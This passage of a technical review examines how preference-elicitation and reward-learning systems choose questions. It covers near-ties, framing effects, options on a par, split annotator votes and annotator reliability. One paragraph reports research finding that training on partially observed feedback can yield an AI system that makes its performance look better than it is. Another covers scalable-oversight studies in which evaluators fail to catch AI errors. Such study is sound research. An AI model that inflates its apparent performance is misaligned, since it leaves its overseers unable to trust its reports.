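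The method estimates parameters, but it is still decision-focused because it estimates each one only as precisely as its effect on the final model justifies. The true parameters are unknown before training, so the calculation uses the original model's parameters instead. Han and colleagues prove that this substitution worsens the result by at most a constant factor, which depends on how far the original parameters are from the true ones.

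The tests used increasingly realistic problems:

- In artificial problems that matched the theory exactly, the practical method did almost as well as a version that knew the true parameters. It beat choosing pairs at random and choosing replies that the original model was likely to give.
- GPT-2-large learned to write positive film reviews from 175 comparisons. In one version, the method chose 175 prompts out of 1,000, and the rival took the first 175. In the other, it chose one pair from eight replies to each prompt, and the rival took the first two replies. Over 30 and 80 runs respectively, the method gave a better balance between positive reviews and staying close to the original model.
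- Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, learned from a set of 160,800 human comparisons of chatbot replies. The method selected 50% or 60% of them, and the rival took the same number from the start of the list. GPT-4.1 then judged replies to 500 test prompts at each of three settings for randomness. The model trained on the selected comparisons won more often at both sizes and all three settings.

These improvements are useful, but the baselines were weak, so the tests show only that careful selection of pairs beats arbitrary selection. They don't show that focusing on the decision works better than focusing on parameters, because no baseline selected pairs by entropy or information gain.

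The criterion also doesn't account for how easy a comparison is. The matrix Σ leaves out the factor p(1 − p), which reflects how predictable the answer is under the logistic model. In the simplest version of the theory, only the difference in features between the two replies matters. A pair can have very different features and still be almost equal in quality, for example when one reply is more detailed and the other is clearer. The third test used comparisons people had already made, so it couldn't show whether the selected pairs were harder to judge.

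### When the decision is not yet known

Decision-focused selection requires knowing the decision in advance. In the flats example, the system stops once the person has picked A over both B and C, when w could still be anywhere from 0.6 to 1. If a new flat then comes onto the market, scoring 8 for closeness and 7 for size, it is better than A for anyone with w below about 0.78. The person's answers are then no longer enough to determine which flat to recommend.

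A parameter-focused system that had asked two more questions, halving the range of w each time, would already have the answer for three-quarters of these people. The decision-focused system would have to ask one new question, "A or the new flat?", which would settle the choice for everyone. Learning w in advance is worthwhile mainly when the person won't be available later or when there will be many new decisions.

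Wilde and colleagues tested how well learned preferences carry over to new situations. They generated 40 simulated users and 200 estimates of each user's weights. For each estimate, they calculated the weight error, the path error in the original driving scenario, and the path error in five new scenarios where the other car started from a different place.

| Task | Correlation of path error with error in new scenarios | Correlation of weight error with error in new scenarios |
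|---|---|---|
| Driving, 4 weights | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| Driving, more features | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| Mobile robot, 19 weights | None | None |

In the driving tasks, an estimate that produced good driving in one scenario usually produced good driving in the others. A small weight error predicted good driving much less reliably. The car drove perfectly in every new scenario when the weight error was below 0.01, but results varied widely when it was larger. Ten questions were rarely enough to bring the error below that threshold.

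This weakens the case for learning the weights to prepare for unknown decisions, because weights that are only roughly right may not carry over well. But the correlations compare two ways of measuring error. They don't show whether choosing questions by regret or by information gain prepares the system better, since the estimates didn't have to come from either method. The new scenarios were also similar to the old one.

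In the third task, each weight belongs to one area of the map, so learning which areas to avoid on one journey gives the robot little information about a journey through different areas. A decision-focused system has no reason to ask about areas that its current journey won't cross. A parameter-focused system could be better if the robot will later make many journeys, but this experiment didn't test that.

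One compromise is to keep measuring information, but only information that helps choose between plans. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, choose the question that reveals most about the difference in total reward between plans that could each still be the best. Their system ignores other details of the reward.

Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, apply a similar idea to surveys of people's values. The designer names a set of target questions that the system will later have to answer on the person's behalf. The system then scores each question it could ask by

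predictive information = uncertainty about the target answers now − expected uncertainty after the answer

The flats example shows how this differs from the other criteria. Suppose the person has picked A over B, so w is between 0.5 and 1, and the target question is "A or C?", a choice that may come up. The pair of invented flats that splits w at 0.75 has an information gain of 1 bit and an EVOI of zero. Its predictive information is about 0.24 bits, because learning that w is above 0.75 would make it certain that the person prefers A to C. Asking "A or C?" directly would give 0.72 bits.

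Xu and colleagues tested the method on World Values Survey answers from people in the United States and Britain. The system could ask each of 848 people up to ten of about 131 questions, then predicted other answers by the same person. It stopped after 8.1 questions on average, with about 94% of the improvement in accuracy that it would have gained from the person's full set of answers. The first two questions provided 70% of that improvement.

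The main baseline was computerized adaptive testing, a standard method for shortening exams and questionnaires. It is parameter-focused, because it places each person on a single scale and chooses the questions that will locate them most precisely. It achieved at most 42% of the possible improvement with any of its stopping rules. But a single scale is a crude description of someone's values, and VISTA describes each person with 32 numbers, so VISTA's better result may be due as much to its model as to its choice of questions.

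VISTA had no statistically reliable advantage over adaptive testing on PrimeX, a survey of Americans' opinions and beliefs about the world. It stopped after a quarter of the questions with 62.5% of the possible improvement, compared with 58.3% for adaptive testing. The same survey gives modest support to the idea that general preferences carry over to specific questions. Predictions of a person's opinions on subjects such as medicine and risk were 2.0 percentage points more accurate when they used that person's answers to 18 general questions about the world than when they used someone else's.

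Predictive information counts all mistakes on the target questions equally, so it gives near-ties more weight than EVOI would. The survey data can't show whether this led to harder questions. Xu and colleagues divided each rating scale at its midpoint and recorded only which side each answer fell on, so a slight leaning looks the same as a strong conviction. The respondents had also answered the full survey beforehand, and a shorter one might have produced more careful answers, since people tend to pay less attention as a long questionnaire goes on.

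## Why a hard question is not always a near-tie

The argument for ignoring near-ties begins with the premise that people err mostly on near-ties. Most of the simulated users described so far behaved that way because researchers had built the logistic response model into them. Real people struggle with near-ties too, but they also give bad answers for other reasons. They may lack facts, be swayed by the form of the question, or find the options so different that neither seems better. When several people answer the same question, the vote may split because they want different things.

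The premise fits only those causes of error that fade as the gap grows.

### Close calls

*Neural Dynamics of Processing Probability Weight and Monetary Magnitude* (2019) reports how people chose between pairs of gambles with prizes in yuan.

| First gamble | Second gamble | Average winnings | Chose the first | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of 50 | 66% chance of 15 | 10 and 9.9 | 45% | 776 ms |
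| 50% chance of 50 | 66% chance of 40 | 25 and 26.4 | 39% | 720 ms |
| 50% chance of 50 | 66% chance of 15 | 25 and 9.9 | 95% | 591 ms |
| 20% chance of 50 | 66% chance of 40 | 10 and 26.4 | 0% | 551 ms |

When the average winnings were close, people split between the gambles and took longer to choose. Average winnings are only a rough stand-in for utility, since someone who dislikes risk might clearly prefer one of the gambles in the first row. The percentages also pool everyone's choices, so a 45% share could come from people with firm but opposite preferences. The slower responses make that less likely, because people with firm preferences usually answer quickly.

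*Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay* (2018), a study of social decisions, comes closer to measuring the gap itself by estimating the utility difference between the options from people's choices. People answered faster when the difference was larger, with or without time pressure. The link was weaker when they had to wait before answering, probably because many had decided before the wait ended.

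This pattern could help a system recognise near-ties. As Konovalov and Krajbich (2019) point out in *Revealed strength of preference*, a choice shows which option someone prefers but not by how much. Response times, however, often get shorter as the preference gets stronger. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses them as a signal of preference strength to train reward models.

Under the logistic model, errors on near-ties also average out over enough independent answers. But *Time will tell* (2018) shows that this depends on the shape of the noise. Suppose a renter's mood varies, so that flat A seems better by 1 on 60% of days and flat B seems better by 3 on the other 40%. The renter picks A most of the time, although B is better by 0.6 on average, and asking more times only makes a majority for A more certain. Response times would hint at this, because the renter would choose A slowly and B quickly.

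### Facts the person can't see

Suppose flat A looks better than flat B by 2 to a renter with γ = 1. But A is above a noisy bar that isn't in the listing, and the noise would lower its value to the renter by 5, so the true gap is 3 in B's favour. The renter sees only the apparent gap of 2 and has an 88% chance of choosing A, the worse flat. A system that applied the logistic model to the true gap would expect an error rate of 5%. The expected loss is 2.64, nearly 19 times what that system would predict.

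A larger true gap wouldn't make the renter's answer more accurate. If the bar were so loud that it lowered A's value to the renter by 10, A would be worse by 8, but the renter would still choose it 88% of the time. Asking 100 renters who have read the same listing wouldn't help either, because the majority would almost always choose A. Response times wouldn't show this systematic error, because the renters would answer as quickly as people who really do prefer A by 2.

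Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study the same problem in AI training. Their evaluators see only part of what a system does and apply the logistic rule to what they believe happened, so a system that hides a mistake gets the same approval as one that didn't make it. Lang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training on such feedback produces a system that makes its performance look better than it is, goes to unnecessary lengths to make a good impression, or both.

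A designer who knows exactly what the evaluators can see may be able to correct for this. Lang and colleagues show that in some cases the feedback is then enough to determine everything that matters about the evaluators' goals. In other realistic cases, several goals fit the feedback equally well, and more answers can't distinguish between them. In the flats example, even if a system takes into account that listings never mention noise, no number of choices between listings will reveal how much a renter minds it.

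Studies of people checking AI output suggest that extra effort can make such errors worse. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two experiments on "scalable oversight", meaning methods that help people check the answers of AI systems more capable than they are. The evaluators knew that the system was usually, but not always, right. The methods had no overall advantage, although in the first experiment, seeing arguments for both answers made people more accurate when the system was wrong. In the second experiment, people researched the question online and became more confident in the system's answer, even when it was wrong.

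The researchers also reanalysed an earlier study that had reported more encouraging results. They found that its evaluators had probably done well because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

Expert evaluators don't always do better. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), experts rated research plans that AI agents had written for a lung cancer project. The measure of agreement between experts was negative, so two experts' scores for the same plan were no more alike than their scores for different plans. On average, experts disagreed about a single plan by more than the difference the study was trying to measure between agents with and without added skills. The ratings were therefore unreliable, but the cause is unclear. The paper suggests that the experts may have needed more training, or that the plans may have been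 hard to judge or similar in quality. If the plans were similar in quality, many of the comparisons were near-ties.

*The Compliance Gap* (2026) is similarly hard to interpret. Ten volunteers read 29 matched pairs of AI sessions and judged from the text alone whether the system had followed its instructions, only appeared to, or followed them in part. The task was deliberately difficult, and their agreement was 0.13 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. By majority vote, they recognised none of the 15 responses that did comply. A shared bias would explain this, but guessing might too. If each volunteer had picked one of the three labels at random, a majority would have chosen the right label for any given response only about 8% of the time, and the group would have missed all 15 about 30% of the time.

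### Answers that depend on how the system asks

A person can have all the facts and still give different answers to equivalent questions. Paul Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) reviews two decades of evidence for this. In one experiment, gamblers in a Las Vegas casino considered two bets. The first offered an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The second offered a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5.

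The gamblers chose each bet about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% asked more for the second. Even among those who had chosen the first bet, 87% priced the second higher. Slovic's explanation is that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it down far enough. When they choose, they pay more attention to the chance of winning.

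The reversals leaned heavily in one direction, whereas random mistakes on near-ties would go both ways. So near-ties alone don't explain them, even though both bets are worth nine chips on average. In a later study, between 40% and 50% of responses showed a reversal of this kind. The researchers traced 90% of the reversals to the difference between pricing and choosing, and most of those to people overpricing the long shot.

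In another experiment, people chose between two road-safety programmes. Programme X saved more lives, but at a higher cost per life, and 67% picked it. Other groups saw the same figures with one missing, and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally attractive. Each answer implied a choice. For example, X cost $55 million in the original figures, so someone who said it would have to cost less than that to match the other programme must prefer the other programme. Only 4% of these implied choices favoured X.

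This suggests that a person's answers to adjustment questions like those given to the roofing professionals may differ systematically from the choices that person would make.

People's choices between two options can be fairly predictable even after they have judged the options equal. Slovic had people adjust pairs of options, such as two baseball players, until both seemed equally valuable. When they later had to choose between the two, they tended to take the one that was better on the more important feature, such as batting average.

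Asking more carefully doesn't easily remove these reversals. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the findings by offering stronger incentives, controlling for question order and letting people say they were indifferent, but the reversals persisted. Later experiments eliminated them only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, which a preference survey rarely provides.

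A system can't just subtract a fixed bias, because the bias's direction depends on whether the choice involves gains or losses. In *Preference reversal in intertemporal decision making* (2024), people tended to choose a small reward soon over a larger one later, but bid more for the larger one. With losses, they tended to choose the larger, later loss, but their bids favoured the smaller, sooner one.

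Preferences can also shift while a person is making up their mind. Simon (2008) found that such shifts had disappeared a week later in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. Several answers from one sitting may therefore share the same temporary shift, and spreading the questions out over time would give a better average. It wouldn't correct a bias caused by the form of the question, because that bias returns whenever the system asks in the same way.

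These results make the gap uncertain. If someone chooses the first bet but puts a higher price on the second, the choice and the price imply gaps with opposite signs. The size of the mistake depends on which gap represents what the person really wants. Slovic concludes that, for complex or unfamiliar decisions, people often construct a preference as they answer instead of reporting one they already had.

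### When a small improvement settles nothing

Some choices stay hard even when the person knows the facts and the wording isn't at fault. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, considers someone choosing between a career in law and one in philosophy. Her starting point is the small-improvement argument, which earlier philosophers had developed:

1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. The law career with an extra $1,000 in salary is better than the same career without it.
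3. The improved law career is still not better than the philosophy career.
4. If the original careers were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other, so the improved law career would beat philosophy. Premise 3 rules this out, so they aren't equally good.
5. The law career is therefore not better than the philosophy career, not worse, and not equally good.

If two flats are nearly tied for someone, however, a clear improvement to one should settle the choice.

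Chang thinks the careers can be compared, though many philosophers conclude from this argument that they can't. She supposes that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and that they aren't equally creative. She then imagines Talentlessi, a terrible sculptor who is clearly less creative than Mozart. A long series of small improvements, each in a single respect, leads from Talentlessi to Michelangelo. It is hard to believe that any one of these steps could turn a sculptor who can be compared with Mozart into one who can't. Chang concludes that Michelangelo can be compared with Mozart too, and that there must be a fourth way for two things to compare, which she calls being "on a par".

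Chang uses a choice between a cup of coffee and a cup of tea to answer the objection that one career may really be better and the person just can't tell which. Someone who has tasted both drinks knows everything relevant to which tastes better to them. They may find that neither does, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the original tea but still not better than the coffee. It would be odd to insist that one of the drinks tastes better to them without their knowing it.

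Chang also describes a hiring committee that has studied two philosophers' work exhaustively and concludes that neither shows more talent. In her view, the committee has positive evidence that neither is better, not just a lack of evidence that one is. This example is less convincing than the coffee and tea, because even a careful committee can miss something. Chang accepts that a sceptic could concede the coffee and tea example and still blame ignorance in cases like careers. Many decisions in preference elicitation are like careers in this respect, since few people have already lived in the flat or had the treatment they are asking about.

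Another objection is that the argument depends on vague language. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023) point out in *The case for comparability* that people say a man with thinning hair isn't bald, but isn't *not* bald either. They mean that he isn't definitely one or the other. In the same way, someone who says that neither career is better may mean only that neither is *definitely* better. Premises 1 and 3 would then leave open that one career is better or that the two careers are equal.

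Chang anticipated this objection. She argued that we can settle a borderline case of baldness by deciding what to call it, while someone facing a hard choice still has a real question to answer. Dorr and colleagues doubt that the two kinds of case feel so different. They also argue that, of any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. Suppose a clarinet career only just counts as good, and the same career with slightly lower pay doesn't. Suppose also that a law career is neither better than, worse than, nor equally as good as either of them. If the law career is good, it must be better than the clarinet career that isn't. If the law career isn't good, it must be worse than the clarinet career that is. Either way, the law career is better or worse than one of the clarinet careers, which contradicts the supposition.

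This relies on the principle that anything good is better than anything that isn't good. Risberg and Carlsson (2024), in *In defense of value incomparability*, respond to the arguments based on that principle and maintain that some things can be incomparable, but the dispute is still open.

### What the gap would be

The three views differ on what the gap is. If the problem is ignorance, the gap is an ordinary number that the person can't work out. It could be large, so the person might lose a great deal by choosing wrongly.

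If the renter's priorities are vague, the gap between two flats is more like a range than a single number. Suppose flat A scores 10 for closeness and 0 for size, and flat B the reverse, so that the gap in A's favour is 20w − 10, where w is the weight on closeness. If the renter's priorities only narrow w to between 0.4 and 0.6, the gap runs from −2 to +2. Adding a new kitchen worth 0.5 to flat A shifts the range to between −1.5 and +2.5, which still doesn't settle the choice. If w were exactly 0.5, the flats would be tied, and the same kitchen would settle the choice by putting A ahead by 0.5.

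A utility function can't represent two options as on a par, because one number can only be higher than, lower than or equal to another. In her later paper *Hard Choices*, Chang describes parity as a difference that has a size but no direction. For example, lemon sorbet and apple pie are very different pleasures, so the difference between them isn't zero, but it doesn't favour either one.

A system could look for such cases by improving one option and asking again. The improvement has to be large compared with the noise in the person's answers. With γ = 10, someone who is indifferent between the flats will choose A more than 99% of the time once it has the new kitchen, so continued hesitation would suggest something other than a near-tie. With γ = 1, they will choose it only 62% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from hesitation.

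Repeating the original question wouldn't reveal the difference. If people choose arbitrarily between options on a par, their answers will split about evenly, and the system will estimate a gap of zero. More answers will make it more confident in that estimate, and it will wrongly predict that a new kitchen would decide the matter.

Whether such questions are safe to ignore therefore depends on which view is right. If the options are on a par, neither choice is a mistake, so a better answer would not help the person. If one career is better and the person can't tell which, they could spend years in the worse one.

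### Split votes

When a system combines answers from many people, an even split can look like a near-tie even though nobody found the question difficult. Suppose half the renters care only about closeness and the other half only about size. Every renter has a gap of 10 between flats A and B, and almost all answer correctly, but the two halves prefer opposite flats, so the vote is 50–50 and the average gap is zero. If the system treats the flats as equal and gives everyone A, half the renters lose 10.

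This happens often in the data that companies use to train language models. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two collections of human judgements about pairs of chatbot replies. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. Annotators disagreed about which reply was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators reported significantly preferring one reply and others reported significantly preferring the other.

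Zhang and colleagues then studied samples of the disagreements to find out what caused them, often finding more than one cause.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the reply | 38% | 44% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Layout | 20% | 32% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

One user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One reply used 356 words and the other 53, and people reasonably differ about which they would rather read. Disagreements over errors are more like the noisy bar case, because some annotators may have missed the error.

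Asking the same people again would be more useful than collecting more votes, which only measures the split more precisely. Someone facing a near-tie will often change their answer, while someone who simply disagrees with the others will repeat it.

Common ways of combining votes discard this distinction. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) counts each tie as half a vote for each reply when preparing its data. With four annotators, the first reply therefore scores 0.5 whether they split two to two or all call the pair a tie.

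Taking the majority's view causes the opposite problem. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on combined HelpSteer2 scores, which run from 1 to 5. The model's scores for two replies differed by an average of 1.57 when annotators had agreed on the better reply, 1.34 when they had strong and opposite preferences, and 0.86 when most had called the pair a tie. The model therefore scored replies that divided people almost as if annotators had agreed on the better reply.

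### Gap and reliability

When one person has a definite gap in value between two options, that gap can be large or small, and the person's answers can be reliable or unreliable in either case. The logistic model ties reliability to the gap, so it allows only easy questions with large gaps and hard questions with small ones. The argument for ignoring near-ties applies only when the gap is small and the answers are unreliable. Split votes and options on a par don't fit any of these four combinations because they have no single gap.

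| | Good reliability | Bad reliability |
|---|---|---|
| **Small gap** | Two identical flats, one of which costs £1 a month less | Two flats whose advantages in size and closeness almost cancel out |
| **Large gap** | Two similar flats, one of them two hours further from work | A quiet flat and a more attractive one above a bar that the listing doesn't mention |

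## When decision-focused selection still asks what people cannot judge

When someone is unreliable about something important, decision-focused selection will collect unreliable answers, because it favors important questions. It is then doubtful that the method avoids the questions people answer worst, or that asking them does no harm. Both claims come from the argument for ignoring near-ties, and they hold if people err only when little is at stake.

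### High stakes can outweigh low reliability

A patient is deciding whether to have an operation. The operation is worth +10 to her if she would cope with the side effects and −10 if she would not, and the two are equally likely. Declining is worth 0. The system can ask whether she thinks she would cope, and she answers correctly with probability p.

If she says yes, and p is above 50%, the system recommends the operation. It is then worth 10p − 10(1 − p) on average, or 10(2p − 1). If she says no, the system recommends declining. Each answer has a probability of 50%, and without asking she could expect 0 whatever she chose, so

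EVOI = 5(2p − 1)

A perfectly reliable answer is worth 5. If she is right only 51% of the time, the answer is worth 0.1.

The system could also ask about the hospital's optional meal plan, which is worth +0.1 or −0.1 to her and which she can judge perfectly. That question has an EVOI of 0.05. A decision-focused system would therefore ask about the operation first, although her answer is barely better than chance. If each question reduced her utility by 0.07, the system would ask about the operation and never about the meal plan.

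This disproves the claim that decision-focused selection avoids the questions people answer badly. It doesn't show that asking is a mistake, since the answer raises her expected utility by 0.1. But a perfect answer would raise it 50 times as much, and if she says yes, there is still a 49% chance that the operation lowers her utility by 10. Reaching 95% accuracy by majority vote would take about 6,800 independent answers, which one patient can't give.

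The problem can't arise in this form under a logistic model with the same γ for every question, because answers then become more reliable as the stakes grow. For the patient to be right only 51% of the time about a gap of 10, γ would have to be 0.004, and she would be guessing about the meals too. The example works only if her reliability depends on the subject. Liu and colleagues point out that the same annotator may be highly reliable on some types of prompt and much less so on others.

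### Trusting the answers too much

EVOI is never negative under the system's own response model, but asking can still do harm if that model is wrong. Suppose the model gives the patient a 90% chance of being right when her real chance is 30%, perhaps because the people who feel most confident beforehand tend to cope worst. The calculated gain from asking is 4, but asking actually loses 2 on average, because 5(2 × 0.3 − 1) = −2. Polling many similar patients and following the majority would bring the loss close to 5, since the majority would almost always be wrong.

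An answer can also do harm even when it is more accurate than a guess. Suppose the system already estimates, from other evidence, an 80% chance that she would cope. Recommending the operation without asking is then worth 6 on average. But if the system treats her answers as 90% accurate, a "no" reverses the recommendation. The table shows the actual gain from asking in each case.

| Her real accuracy (the system assumes 90%) | Real gain from asking, starting at 50–50 | Real gain from asking, starting 80% sure she would cope |
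|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 1 |
| 80% | 3 | 0 |
| 70% | 2 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | −3 |
| 30% | −2 | −5 |

At 70% accuracy, her answer is useful to a system with no other evidence but harmful to one that already has good evidence. With the right response model, the system would have kept its recommendation whatever she said, so the question would have had an EVOI of zero.

Choosing which questions to ask can create a bias. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) considers language models that stand in for human annotators. A judge's errors may cancel out over the ordinary mix of comparisons, but active selection changes the mix. For example, a judge might overrate long replies to coding questions and underrate long replies to everything else. If the system asks mostly about coding, it will overestimate how much people like long replies, and testing the judge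 on the ordinary mix would not have revealed the problem. This can also happen with parameter-focused selection.

Active selection can also do poorly even when the answers are right. The main experiments in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) used simulated answers that were always correct, yet one method did much worse on two of 12 control tasks when it chose its own questions than when it asked random ones.

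Even truthful answers can mislead a system that misinterprets them. In *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall*, Zhang, Delage and Xu (2026) simulated a decision maker who weighs risks according to cumulative prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities and treat losses differently from gains. They analysed the answers as if this person used the true probabilities. From 40 questions on, the system had ruled out the true utility function. It also overestimated the risk of a financial position, so it would have required too much cash to cover it.

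### One wrong answer under minimax regret

The standard form of minimax regret has no response model and treats every answer as certain. *Possibilistic Preference Elicitation by Minimax Regret* (Adam and Destercke, 2021) illustrates the danger with a menu of sandwiches, each scored from 0 to 10 for flavour and for cheapness. Duck scores 10 for flavour and 0 for cheapness, fish 8 and 4, ham 7 and 7, and cheese 5 and 9. For a customer who puts a weight of 0.9 on flavour and 0.1 on cheapness, duck is worth 9, fish 7.6, ham 7 and cheese 5.4.

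This customer isn't concentrating and picks fish over duck. The system then rules out any weight on flavour above 2/3, and no later answer can make 0.9 possible again.

If the system continues with the current-solution strategy, it now favours cheese and asks the customer to compare it with ham. The customer truthfully picks ham, which narrows the weight to between 1/2 and 2/3. Ham is the best sandwich everywhere in that range, so the system recommends it with a calculated regret of zero. But the customer's real regret is 2. Their wrong answer led to a loss larger than the 1.4 gap between the two options in that question, even though every question was about sandwiches on the menu.

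Adam and Destercke measured the effect in 200 simulations, each with 30 options. The simulated users answered correctly 70% of the time and at random otherwise, and the system asked up to 15 questions. With standard minimax regret, the real regret averaged 0.105 on options scored from 0 to 1. The calculated regret fell as users answered more questions, but the real regret could rise.

A wrong answer is harmless if the weights it eliminates would have led to the same choice. For example, if the customer's true weight had been 0.68, picking fish over duck would also have been a mistake, but ham would still have been the best sandwich.

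### The easy questions run out

A system that asks the most valuable questions first may run into what could be called depletion, where it has settled everything the person can judge and only questions they can't judge remain.

Suppose the patient faces two separate operations, each worth +10 or −10 with equal odds. She can correctly predict how she would cope with one 95% of the time, and with the other only 55% of the time. The questions have EVOIs of 4.5 and 0.5, so the system asks about the familiar operation first. Asking about it again has no value when the system looks only one question ahead, because a second answer that contradicted the first would only return the odds to 50–50. The system therefore moves on to the unfamiliar operation.

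At the start, the expected loss from not knowing the truth is 10, with 5 from each operation. After the two answers, it is 5, and 4.5 of that comes from the unfamiliar operation.

Depletion matters little when the remaining questions are hard because the options are nearly tied, since the system has nearly finished and little is left to lose. This seems to have happened in the late rounds of the driving test by Wilde and colleagues. If the questions are hard because the person lacks facts or experience, a great deal may still be at stake. This harmful kind of depletion follows mathematically whenever reliability varies by subject, but we can't learn how common it is from users simulated with a single logistic model.

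### Options that are too similar or too strange

Viappiani and Boutilier proved that a system can build its best question from options it might recommend. As the system learns more, these options tend to become closer in value, which makes the questions harder to answer.

The example with three flats shows this on a small scale. With γ = 1 and every w equally likely, the gap between A and B averages 5, and people choose wrongly about 7% of the time. Given that the person prefers A to B, the next question is "A or C?". The gap between A and C averages 1.7, and the error rate is about 21%.

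The theorem doesn't guarantee convergence, since A and B are both serious candidates and can differ by 10. Convergence is more likely in a crowded market, where many options suit the same person. It also does little damage under the logistic model, where mistakes between similar options lose little value.

The exception is when the options are similar only in the features the system has data on. If the last two flats look almost equally good in their listings, something the listings omit, like the noisy bar, may matter more than everything they include.

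The first regret-based questions can have the opposite problem. The imaginary adversary often picks a utility function at the edge of the possible set and names the best option for someone with those tastes. The first question about the sandwiches compares ham with duck, which is the best choice only if flavour has a weight of at least 0.7. People can easily imagine an expensive duck sandwich, but a patient may find it much harder to imagine a treatment that suits only people who would accept almost any side effect for a slightly longer life.

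A logistic model would overstate how reliably people can judge such options, as with the invented flats scoring 100. Viappiani and Boutilier call the assumption of a true utility function a "methodological convenience", and someone comparing two unfamiliar extremes may be constructing a preference while answering.

The problem with extremes is plausible but untested, because the regret experiments by Viappiani and Boutilier, by Boutilier and colleagues, and by Wilde and colleagues all used simulated people. The problem should be smaller when people are familiar with the extremes, or when the system gives less weight to improbable utility functions, as Wilde and colleagues' method does.

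### Estimating how reliable each answer is

The most direct remedy is a better response model. If the model accounted for the patient being right only 30% of the time, the system could recommend the opposite of what she said and gain 2 instead of losing 2. But it is hard to measure how reliable she is without already knowing the correct answers.

When several people answer the same questions, their agreement offers some evidence. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each pair of chatbot replies has a true label, either a win for one reply or a tie. The method estimates the true labels, giving more weight to reliable annotators, and then estimates each annotator's reliability by comparing their answers with those labels. It repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

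They applied this to MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the collections in which annotators often disagreed. Average reliability was 0.646 and 0.617, where picking among the three labels at random would score about 0.33. The method labelled 29% of pairs in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2 as ties, compared with about 12% in each when all annotators counted equally. The method removes ties from the training data and gives less weight to pairs on which reliable annotators disagree.

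Huang and colleagues compared models trained with and without these changes, using three training methods, two base models and three measures of quality. The changes improved 32 of 36 results, 15 of them by a statistically significant margin. On one benchmark, a model's win rate rose from 43.7% to 46.6%.

These are useful gains, but the method measures reliability by agreement with the estimated consensus. If every annotator has read the same misleading listing, those who make the usual mistake will look the most reliable. Each annotator also gets a single score for all subjects, so the method would miss that a patient is reliable about food but unreliable about surgery. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so the researchers used the position of each answer in the data as a stand-in.

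Other methods avoid unreliable comparisons. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) constructs questions that should be informative and have high-confidence answers. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found in simulations that ambiguous answers led to higher and more variable regret, and suggests that designers may need to filter them out. Filtering is sensible when better questions can replace the bad ones, but it doesn't help the patient in the operation example, because no other question there reveals how she would cope.

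### Choosing whom to ask

If one person can't answer a question, someone else might be able to. In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) let the system decide when to ask and whom to ask. In their main example, the system recommends AI conferences to a doctoral student and can ask three professors which kinds of paper are most relevant. The professors' γ values are 0, 0.01 and 50, so the first guesses at random, the second does little better, and the third almost never errs.

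The researchers ran 20 versions of this problem. The system that chose both when and whom to ask earned the highest average reward, ahead of systems that collected answers for a fixed period and then stopped learning. When the system could choose only when to ask and a random professor answered, it typically failed to identify the best conference.

A less reliable person can be more informative than a more reliable one. In the example, benchmark papers have a relevance of 5, and the best conference depends on whether application papers have a relevance of 8 or 6. The professor with a γ of 50 would prefer application papers every time in both cases. A professor with a γ of 1 would prefer them 95% of the time if their relevance is 8 and 73% of the time if it is 6, so the system could estimate the gap from how often this professor makes mistakes. But for the professor with a γ of 0.01, the two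 percentages differ by only half a percentage point, and the system would need roughly 100,000 answers to tell them apart.

Freedman and colleagues give each professor the same reliability on every subject. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) lets reliability vary with the context and chooses the question and the annotator together. Its method outperformed those that chose only the question or only the annotator. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) sends the pairs on which a reward model is most uncertain to a stronger language model. If the reward model is uncertain because the replies are nearly equal, the stronger judge adds little.

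*Improving annotator selection in Active Learning using a mood and fatigue-aware Recommender System* (2025) describes a common way to combine a question's value with an annotator's performance, by multiplying a score for each. If the performance score is plain accuracy, someone who guesses on a two-way question still earns half the full score. The EVOI formula multiplies by 2p − 1 instead, which correctly gives a guess no value.

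Adding more people helps only if their errors differ. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, work out how much. A system learns over K rounds from M sources, such as annotators or reward models. In each round, a source's probability of preferring one option may deviate from the ideal probability, and ω is the limit on the sum of these deviations for any one source. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the total regret of their method is at most

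√(K / M) + ω

With 10,000 rounds and ω = 50, this comes to 150 for one source and 60 for 100 sources, and it never falls below 50. Shi and colleagues also prove that no method can avoid the ω term in the worst case. A system that pools the answers as if they were unbiased can have regret of about ω√K, or 5,000 in this example. These figures leave out constants, so they show the pattern and not the actual regret.

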